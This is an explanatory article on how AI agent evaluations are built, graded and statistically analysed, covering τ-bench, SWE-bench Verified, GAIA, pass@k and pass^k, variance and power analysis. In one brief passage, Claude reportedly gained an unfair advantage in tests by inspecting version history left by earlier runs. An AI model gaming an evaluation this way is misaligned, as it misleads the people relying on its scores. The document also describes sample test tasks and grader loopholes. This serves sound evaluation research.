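# Evaluating generative AI agents for accuracy, reliability and compliance, and checking that the evaluations are valid

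## How an agent evaluation is built and what it is meant to measure

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which produces text in reply to text) that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. For example, a program that looks up a customer's order, checks it against the shop's refund policy and issues the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. Developers offer agents that write software, answer customers, search the web and operate desktop programs. The organisations that use them want to know how often the agents complete their tasks, how reliably they do so, and whether they break any rules.

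An agent evaluation is a test meant to answer these questions with evidence. An evaluator gives the agent tasks under controlled conditions, records what it does, and scores the record or the result. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks, usually public, with a fixed scoring method, so that different agents can take the same test. Much of the literature draws on three benchmarks.

τ-bench (the Greek letter tau) simulates customer service at an airline and a shop. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024 and has extended it since, most recently in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*.

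SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent must change the project's code so that a hidden set of tests passes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and later stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons: many tests rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

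GAIA consists of 466 questions that people find simple but that require web browsing and other tools to answer. People got 92% of them right, and GPT-4 with plugins got 15% (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023, *GAIA*). Each question has a single reference answer, and the standard grader accepts only an exact match (*JoyAgent-JDGenie*, 2025).

### The parts of an evaluation

Papers use different names for largely the same parts of an agent evaluation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The guide proposes a demanding standard for these criteria: two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed.

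The environment is everything the agent can see and change during the test. For a coding agent it is a copy of a software project, and for a customer-service agent it is a mock company. The 2025 version of the mock airline, in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach this data only through tools, which are functions it can call by name. Six of the airline's tools read the database and six write to it. The environment must be reset before every attempt. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts.

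A language model only produces text. The scaffold is the software that turns some of this text into tool calls, feeds the results back to the model, keeps a memory of what has happened and repeats the cycle until the work is over. Any score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind a public ranking hosted at Princeton University, lists both for each result. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in one scaffold, at a cost of about $666, and 57.6% in another, at about $1,686. The two entries also differ in the model's settings, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) instead uses the same scaffold for every model, so that differences between agents come from the models. However, a buyer can learn little from this comparison about how a model would do in the scaffold that its own developer built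 for it.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where it is visible. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

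A grader (a program, a language model or a person) then scores the finished run, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the headline figure is the average over runs and tasks. Some evaluations give partial credit, which Anthropic's engineers favour for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails at once.

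### Why agents are harder to grade than question-answering models

Grading a multiple-choice exam takes little more than an answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with grading an agent's output, which can be free text, code or edited files. These outputs have no standard form, and more than one may be correct.

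There is also usually more than one right way to complete a task. Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, for example. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 was given a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The loophole gave the customer a better result than the benchmark's intended solution, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

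Unlike a wrong answer in an exam, a wrong tool call can have side effects. *SABER* (2025) divided agents' actions on τ-bench into those that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only gather information, and used a regression to find out which kind predicts failure. Each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55 to 92% on airline tasks and by 87 to 96% on retail tasks, across three models. This is partly due to the benchmark's design, because its grader mainly checks the final database, which only state-changing actions can alter. But it also reflects the work itself, since an unnecessary refund does a company more harm than an unnecessary lookup.

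The biggest difficulty for grading is that the same agent may act differently the next time it attempts a task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can change the steps that follow. Sometimes the environment also changes between runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on GAIA as inherently random, partly because the agents retrieve live web pages.

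In customer-service tests, a second language model plays the customer, and it also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in the retail tasks, and a critical error rate of 12%. In a new set of telecom tasks, they gave the simulated customer a mock phone with a limited number of functions, and the rates fell to 16% and 6%. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark with simulated customers, uses fixed data and executable tools for the rest of the environment, which leaves the two language models as the main source of variation.

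### One task from start to finish

For example, a customer bought a basic economy ticket three days ago and now wants a later flight. The airline's policy, in simplified form, doesn't allow basic economy tickets to be changed at all, or to be cancelled more than 24 hours after booking, so the agent should refuse.

The task's author writes a success criterion and a set of instructions for the language model that plays the customer, and the agent sees neither. The instructions cover who the customer is, what she wants, and what to do if the agent refuses, such as insisting that somebody on the phone has already approved the change. The success criterion in this task is that the database is the same at the end as it was at the start. The agent receives the text of the policy, a list of tools and the customer's opening message.

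The agent asks for her user number and calls a tool that fetches her details, then another that fetches the reservation. The reservation shows the ticket class and booking time. The agent checks these against the policy, tells her that it cannot change the flight, and explains why. She replies that a colleague approved the change. The agent still refuses, she gives up, and the run ends. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, finds no difference, and passes the run. If the agent had given in and called the tool that updates flights, the databases would have differed and the run would have failed.

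Real task files look much like this. The *τ²-bench* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, shows one in which a customer, Raj Sanchez, wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia more than 24 hours after booking it. If the agent refuses, he is to mention that a customer support representative approved the cancellation. He is not to go ahead without a refund. The file lists two expected tool calls, both read-only, and one sentence for a grader to check: "Agent should not approve the cancellation."

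### Accuracy, reliability and rule compliance

Did the agent get the right result? That is the question of accuracy, and for a single run the comparison of databases answers it.

Reliability depends partly on whether the agent would do the same thing again, which a single run can't show. Suppose the agent refuses the forbidden change in eight runs out of ten. Its accuracy on this task is 80%, but if each call is an independent attempt, a customer who calls five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting the change at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The gap between single-run accuracy and consistency can be large in practice. When Sierra added banking tasks to τ-bench in March 2026, it reported that the best model passed 25.5% of them on one run but only 9.3% on all four of four runs. (On the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, leading models routinely passed more than 80% on one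 run.) Reliability also covers how well an agent handles small changes in the task or the tools, and whether its failures are predictable.

Rule compliance is whether the agent followed the rules while carrying out the task. In the airline example it is easy to confuse with accuracy, because the right result is a refusal. But suppose the policy also requires the agent to verify a caller's identity before discussing a booking. An agent that reads out the itinerary without verifying the caller, then correctly refuses the change, has broken that rule but still passes because the database is unchanged. Conversely, an agent that refuses every request will break few rules about changes and refunds, but it will be useless.

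In the formal description of τ²-bench by Barres and colleagues, the state *S* of a run has two components. S_world holds the databases, and S_history holds every message, action and observation. The reward is a function *R*: *S* → [0, 1]. A grader that only compares databases checks only S_world, so it misses breaches that appear only in S_history, such as carelessly reading out an itinerary.

Measurements support treating accuracy, consistency and compliance as distinct. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the τ-bench airline tasks lists a separate score for each, based on 26 of the original 50 tasks (the rest had faulty answer keys or unclear instructions). One agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for the consistency of its outcomes, while another with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50. An inaccurate agent can score high on consistency because failing the same tasks every time is perfectly consistent.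 Compliance follows accuracy more closely, but an agent with 59.2% accuracy scores 0.92 for compliance and one with 73.8% scores 0.88. With only 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between agents mean little, but the 0.19 gap in consistency is not small.

### Kinds of grader

State comparison, the method used in the airline example, checks whether the environment after the run matches an expected state. An agent can pass with any sequence of actions that produces that state. The method can't detect anything that doesn't change the environment, such as a false promise to the customer.

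Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of them. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second set passes before the fix and should still pass afterward, which guards against the fix breaking other parts of the code. Because the tests run the code, they can accept a fix that nobody anticipated. But they catch only the errors that the test writers thought of, so a faulty fix may pass.

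Text matching compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, either as a whole or by searching for the reference inside a longer reply. It is fast, cheap and perfectly repeatable, but it checks spelling rather than meaning, so a search for "Paris" will accept "certainly not Paris". Text matching, state comparison and unit tests are all code-based graders, which apply fixed checks and involve no judgement at the time of grading.

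An LLM judge is a language model that reads the agent's answer or transcript and scores it against written criteria. It can assess things that no fixed check can, such as whether the agent explained its refusal clearly. But El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the judge's verdicts inherit the underlying model's biases and failure modes.

Evaluators test an LLM judge against labels from human graders, preferably experts. Because human graders are slow and expensive, few evaluations use them for every run.

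Most evaluations mix these methods. In τ²-bench, by Barres and colleagues, a task can combine up to five checks: a database comparison, programmed assertions about the final state, plain-language assertions about the conversation, a check that the agent told the customer certain facts, and a check that the expected tool calls occurred. The last check is contentious. Anthropic's engineers warn against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate, and they advise grading what the agent produces rather than the path it takes. Yet their own sample refund task requires the agent to call a tool that verifies the customer's identity. The two positions are compatible. Requiring a particular path penalizes valid alternatives when only the result matters, but a grader must check the path to test a rule that governs it.

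### Task validity and outcome validity

Someone who reads a score wants to infer an ability from it, and Zhu and colleagues break this inference into two steps. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader awards a pass if and only if the agent in fact completed the task. With both in place there is a chain of equivalences:

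ability ⇔ completed task ⇔ pass

An evaluation can give the wrong result because of its task or its grader. If the task has a shortcut, an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, and if the task is impossible, even an able agent will fail. The grader can also be so lenient that it passes bad work, or so rigid that it fails good work. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found task or grader faults in most of them.

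This can easily happen in the airline task. An agent that returns nothing, whatever the customer writes, also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity, because the silent agent can neither look up a booking nor interpret a ticket rule. One could equally blame the grader for treating silence as a refusal. The silent agent would also pass the plain-language assertion in the Sanchez file, because it does not approve the cancellation. It would fail if the evaluation counted the two expected lookups towards success.

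### Two senses of compliance

"Compliance" has two senses. Rule compliance is whether an agent, such as the airline's, follows a policy during a run. Lawyers and auditors use the word to mean regulatory compliance, which is whether an organisation meets a law or a standard. A good result in one does not amount to a good result in the other.

An agent's compliance with its policy and an organisation's compliance with the law are connected, because evaluation results can serve as evidence. El Filali and Bedar argue that the tasks, pass thresholds and grading logic are part of the record an organisation needs for internal audit, external assurance and incident analysis. They also note that the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, call for evaluation but don't specify which tests or scores would be enough. A compliance score of 0.98 on an airline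 benchmark therefore has no legal meaning by itself. The agent may follow its policy exactly while the policy denies passengers a refund they are legally owed. An airline whose agent occasionally breaks company policy may still meet its legal duties, if the law only requires it to measure such lapses, document them and keep them within limits.

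## The statistics of repeated runs

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators run every task several times. For each task, they record the number of runs, n, and the number that succeeded, c. Going from these counts to a claim about the agent takes some elementary probability. Evaluators must also decide whether the claim covers only the tasks in the benchmark or also other tasks like them, and many don't state which they chose.

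### Three measures from the same counts

Suppose an agent attempts a task k times, and each run independently succeeds with probability p. All k runs succeed with probability pᵏ. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On a benchmark, pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks, pass^k is the average of pᵏ, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

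Pass@k comes from code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred. The measure suits programming because unit tests can identify a working attempt. Without the tests, the extra attempts help much less. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of the problems in at least one of 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average token log-probability was chosen.

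An airline can't rebook a passenger five times and keep the best result. For work like this, the original *τ-bench* paper (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, a metric under which an agent gets credit only if it succeeds every time.

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator has to estimate all three measures from c and n. Write C(n,k) for the number of different sets of k runs that one can pick from n. Of these sets, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. The estimates for one task are therefore:

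- pass@1: c/n
- pass@k: 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k)
- pass^k: C(c,k)/C(n,k)

The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks. Any set of k different runs consists of k independent attempts, which all succeed with probability pᵏ, so the fraction of such sets that contain only successes has expected value pᵏ. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its estimates would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times.

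Estimating pass^k as (c/n)ᵏ overstates it on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. This formula amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one lucky run can count several times. The matching formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, understates pass@k on average.

These statistics assume that runs are independent, and evaluators can break that assumption without noticing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a crude case, in which evaluators take n to be the number of unit tests applied to a single program rather than the number of attempts at writing it. A subtler problem arises when runs share hidden conditions, such as a cache or a prompt template. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that the true pass^k is then at least as high as the average success rate to the power k, because successes and failures cluster.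 Ten runs on an afternoon when a booking tool is slow provide less information about the agent than ten runs spread over a month.

### Eight successes in ten runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass^8. There are C(10,8) = 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one of them includes only successes, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, which is more than seven times as high.

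The two figures are compatible, because c is itself a matter of luck. An agent whose true success probability is 0.8 will not always succeed exactly eight times in ten:

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result if p = 0.8 | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

Weighting each estimate by its probability gives 10.7 + 5.4 + 0.7 + 0 = 16.8%, the correct value. But for a single task, the estimate is 2.2% or less about 62% of the time and 100% one time in nine. The shortcut is about as noisy, and its average is 28.7%. It gives 16.8% when there are eight successes, but the evaluator cannot know that this was a typical draw.

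Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the noise. Pick two sets of k runs at random, and let w(r) be the chance that they have exactly r runs in common. The variance of the pass^k estimate for one task is then

Σ w(r) × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), summed over r from 1 to k.

The more the sets overlap, the less new information each one adds. For p = 0.8, k = 8 and n = 10, any two sets share at least six runs, and the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is 30 percentage points. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error to 3 points because the errors mostly cancel, but it would not reduce the shortcut's bias of 12 points.

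More runs per task also help, but more slowly. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends between 2k and 4k runs for a stable pass@k. Even with 32 runs for k = 8, the standard error of pass^8 for the single task in the example is still 13 points, so the rule works for benchmark averages but not for judging individual tasks. If all ten of ten runs succeed, putting the observed success rate into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an agent that fails a fifth of the time has about a one in nine chance of succeeding in all ten.

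### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 80% but behave differently across repeated runs. One might always solve the same 80% of the tasks and never solve the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run.

| | pass@1 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gambler | 80% | 16.8% | more than 99.99% |

A company can find out which requests the specialist fails and send those to a person. The gambler has no fixed set of requests that it fails, but retrying a failed request works well if there is a way to check the result.

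These agents are the two extremes for an average of 80%. Any other agent with that average has a pass^8 between 16.8% and 80%, depending on how much its chance of success varies from task to task. An average score alone is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k. In the first τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on one run. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. More recent agents also fall between the extremes. Kimi-K3, the best of the 11 models in *E-Bench* (2026), averaged 73.8%, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. An agent with the same average that was equally likely to pass every task would have had a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 40%.

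*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from ability. The ratio is the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task will also succeed in its next k − 1 runs of that task. For k = 8, the ratio is 100% for the specialist and 21% for the gambler.

### Variation between tasks and within them

The specialist and the gambler differ in the source of their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Between-task variance measures how much the success probability p differs from one task to another. Within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, measures how much the result of a given task changes from run to run. By the law of total variance, the two add up to the variance of a random run on a random task, which for pass-or-fail scores with mean μ is always μ(1 − μ). Both agents have a total variance of 0.16, all of it between tasks for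 the specialist and within tasks for the gambler.

Most agents are a mixture. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks on which an agent's mean score is 0.6. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and suppose that 0.15 of it lies between tasks and 0.09 within them. If the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, both parts matter, because a different draw of 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. The standard error is

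√((0.15 + 0.09/n) / 100).

If the evaluator only wants to know the agent's true average on these same 100 tasks, the luck of the draw drops out, and the standard error is √((0.09/n) / 100). In percentage points:

| Runs per task | New tasks of the same kind | These same 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Repeated runs keep improving the estimate for these tasks, but they soon stop improving the estimate for new ones. Even with unlimited runs of these tasks, the error for new tasks would still be 3.9 points. If the evaluator can do 500 runs and find enough tasks, running 500 different tasks once each would reduce that error to 2.2 points.

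Treating five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too small for estimating scores on new tasks and too large for repeat runs of the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks and found that this mistake made the standard error almost three times too small. The remedy is to average each task's runs, then compute the standard error from those averages. Anthropic notes that Inspect, an open-source evaluation toolkit, does this when the user sets a number of "epochs" (repeats). Resampling whole tasks can achieve the same. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark with eight runs per task, draws 10,000 random samples of tasks and reports how much the scores vary between samples.

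The evaluator needs at least two runs per task to separate the two parts. Observed success rates vary more than the true ones because each contains some luck. With five runs per task in the example, the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.168, and the evaluator would subtract 0.09/5 = 0.018 to recover 0.15.

The share of the total variance that lies between tasks is the intraclass correlation. Here it is 0.15/0.24, or about 0.63, while it is 1 for the specialist and 0 for the gambler. It equals the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) notes that Mustahsan and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a measure of the stability of agent evaluations. But it depends on the tasks as well as the agent. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has an intraclass correlation of zero, though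 few customers would call it unstable. Pass^k doesn't have this problem. The two measures are related, since pass^2 equals the squared mean plus the between-task variance, or 0.36 + 0.15 = 51% in the example.

Evaluators sometimes try to remove within-task variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run is no lower than before, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. The evaluator is also testing the model at a different setting from the one people will use.

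### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The two error columns in the table correspond to two kinds of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalised accuracy as performance on all the similar items that could have been in the set. Both may have the same best estimate, such as 60%, but the uncertainty around it differs.

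Whether an evaluator needs benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy depends on the decision. A company that keeps a list of 100 requests its agent must handle, and reruns it after every update, needs benchmark accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the similar example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. Someone choosing an agent to handle requests from future customers needs generalised accuracy, as do most readers of a leaderboard.

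The weak point in generalised accuracy is the phrase "similar to". The formulas treat the benchmark's tasks as random draws from a larger population, but τ-bench's tasks were written by hand, not sampled from real customer calls, and each was revised until it had a single correct outcome. A standard error for "new tasks" therefore applies to more tasks written in the same way, and it may be a poor guide to accuracy in a real call centre. Milletarì and Kundu likewise point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

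NIST compared several ways of calculating benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The usual formula divides the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a significant lead on a benchmark does not establish that a model would also do better on similar questions outside it.

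NIST's main proposal is to use generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of success are the sum of an ability term for the AI model and a difficulty term for the question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability + ease of the question

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (ease 0) and a 27% chance of correctly answering one with an ease of −2. The procedure fits all the results together, so the answers of all 22 AI models help estimate each question's difficulty. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses this design to compare six versions of Google's Gemini, with a separate difficulty for each of 428 test items and each of the nine subtests they belong to.

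In NIST's data, mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The AI models scored about 83% on each of two sets of BIG-Bench Hard problems, one about reading tables and one about spotting logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the table problems than on the fallacy problems, but less between repeated answers to the same question. Mixed models also estimate how difficult each question is, which can reveal problems with the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

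This method requires more assumptions. The standard form assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that, after accounting for ability, a question is equally hard for every AI model. The second assumption is doubtful for agents, because a task may be easy for an agent whose scaffold includes a good search tool and nearly impossible for one without it. Evaluators can add terms for such interactions and check the fit, but they need more data. NIST's three benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and how well the method works for long tasks with tools remains to be shown.

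Simpler methods also have conditions. Intervals of ±1.96 standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which holds for large numbers of independent tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically, on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The original τ-bench, for example, has 50 airline tasks. Intervals can also be too narrow when related tasks are treated as independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for the links between questions on the same passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Coding tasks from the same software project, or support tasks built around the same mock customer, may be linked in the same way.

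### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Buyers and developers usually want to know which of two agents is better. If both take the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other task by task and analyse the differences. This is a paired comparison. A hard task pulls down both agents, so much of the between-task variance cancels. With C for the covariance of the two agents' success probabilities, the variance of the difference for one run per task is

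Var(A) + Var(B) − 2C.

Suppose a second agent also has a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.09. If the two agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8, then C = 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The standard error of the difference would be 6.9 points on separate sets of 100 tasks, 4.9 points on the same 100 tasks, and 3.1 points on the same tasks with five runs of each. Repetition reduces the standard error more here than it did for a single agent's score, because pairing has already removed most of the between-task variance, which repetition can't reduce.

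Across a large number of real comparisons, Wang found that once the scores are paired, the noise within questions is usually larger than the noise between them. On the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem can detect a difference of about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. For readers who have only the published scores, Wang offers the rule of thumb that, with one run per task, the variance of the paired difference is roughly μ(1 − μ). For two agents that score around 60% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, that gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could be luck.

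Paired tests can also address reliability directly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses two. McNemar's test uses only whether an agent solves a task on every run. If b tasks become fully reliable after a change and c tasks stop being fully reliable, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A change that gains 20 tasks and loses 8 gives 5.1, which is significant. A change that gains 60 and loses 48 gives only 1.3, since a net gain of 12 could easily be chance when so many tasks change. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it can detect a task that improves from one success in three to two. In the paper, clarifying the instructions given to the Kimi model produced a net gain of nine fully reliable tasks, which was not significant on McNemar's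 test, but the rise in success counts was significant on the Wilcoxon test.

A table of ten agents contains 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten agents were equal. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses Dunnett's test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons when several models are compared with one baseline. Four of its models did not differ significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but they may still differ in quality, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

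### One model before and after training

The November 2026 framework by Milletarì and Kundu at Microsoft combines most of these methods. It has three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within each scenario, and runs of each task. It uses the law of total variance to carry uncertainty from each level up to the next. Its pass^k and pass@k formulas require pass-or-fail scores. The framework also requires that the agent stay the same throughout and that runs be independent once the task is fixed.

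The researchers applied it to the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (additional training by trial and error), using 507 tasks in five business scenarios. The average success rate rose in every scenario, from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support but only from 64.0% to 67.9% in retail. If the two banking scores came from unrelated tasks, their standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points would give the difference between them a standard error of about 4.5 points. The paper compares the two versions task by task and reports a standard error of 1.2 points for this difference.

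Pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly, while the estimates of pass^k rose. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve but did not enable it to solve many new ones. The arithmetic of pass@20 supports this conclusion. A task whose success rate rises from 30% to 60% has a pass@20 above 99.9% both before and after, so pass@20 mostly measures whether the model can solve the task at all.

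Some tasks also got worse even though the average improved. In banking support, 69 tasks improved, 28 got worse and 7 stayed the same. The change was larger than its 95% margin of error for 46 of these 104 tasks, compared with about five expected by chance alone. A bank whose most common request was one of the tasks that got worse would be worse off with the model that has the higher average.

### Choosing the number of runs

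Evaluators use power analysis to decide in advance how large an evaluation must be. They choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable risk of a false alarm (usually 5%) and the desired chance of detecting a real difference (usually 80%).

Bjarnason and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, apply it to repeated runs of a whole benchmark. Let σ be the standard deviation of the benchmark score from one run to the next, and Δ the difference to detect. With the usual risk levels, each agent needs at least

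15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

complete runs of the benchmark. They take σ = 1.5 points, the median in their own experiments on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a difference of 2 points then takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the work. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve sets of ten runs passed a test for this, though ten runs are too few for the test to catch anything but large departures.

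Since σ comes from repeating the same 500 tasks, this calculation concerns benchmark accuracy only. Miller gives a formula for generalised accuracy, in which the answer is a number of tasks. At the same risk levels it is

7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/n + σ²_B/n) / Δ²,

where ω² is the variance between tasks that remains after pairing, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two agents' within-task variances, and n is the number of runs per task. In one example without any within-task noise, Miller needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Neither GAIA nor SWE-bench Verified has more than half that number.

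In the example of the two paired agents, ω² is 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.24 = 0.06 and both within-task variances are 0.09. To detect a difference of 5 points on new tasks, the evaluator needs 754 tasks with one run each, or 302 tasks with five runs each. The second plan needs twice as many runs but 452 fewer tasks, which may be worthwhile if experts have to write every task by hand. If there are only 100 tasks, six runs of each are enough to detect a 5-point difference on those tasks. No number of runs is enough to detect a 5-point difference on new tasks, because the smallest difference that 100 tasks can reliably detect, even with unlimited runs, is 6.9 points.

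## Experiments that repeat and disturb the same tasks

Researchers measure how much real agents' results vary either by running an agent many times on the same tasks without changing anything, or by changing something that should not matter, such as the wording of a request or the format of a date.

### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published an experiment with 60,000 transcripts from SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The researchers wrote the first scaffold, nano-agent, which is minimal. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and the developers of DeepSWE-preview had used it in training. Each of the six model-scaffold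 pairs attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature recommended for the model and ten times at temperature zero.

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pair and the temperature. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. An evaluator who ran the benchmark once could have reported either the lowest or the highest score.

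Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the score for any of the six pairs. In theory, it should make repeated runs identical, because the model then always chooses the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest probability. The average score did change for some models. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's stayed at about 64%. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to get reproducible results may therefore test a much weaker agent whose scores vary just as much.

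For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, the agent solved 15.5% of the tasks every time and 47.1% of them never. Whether it solved the other 37.4% in a given run depended partly on chance. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

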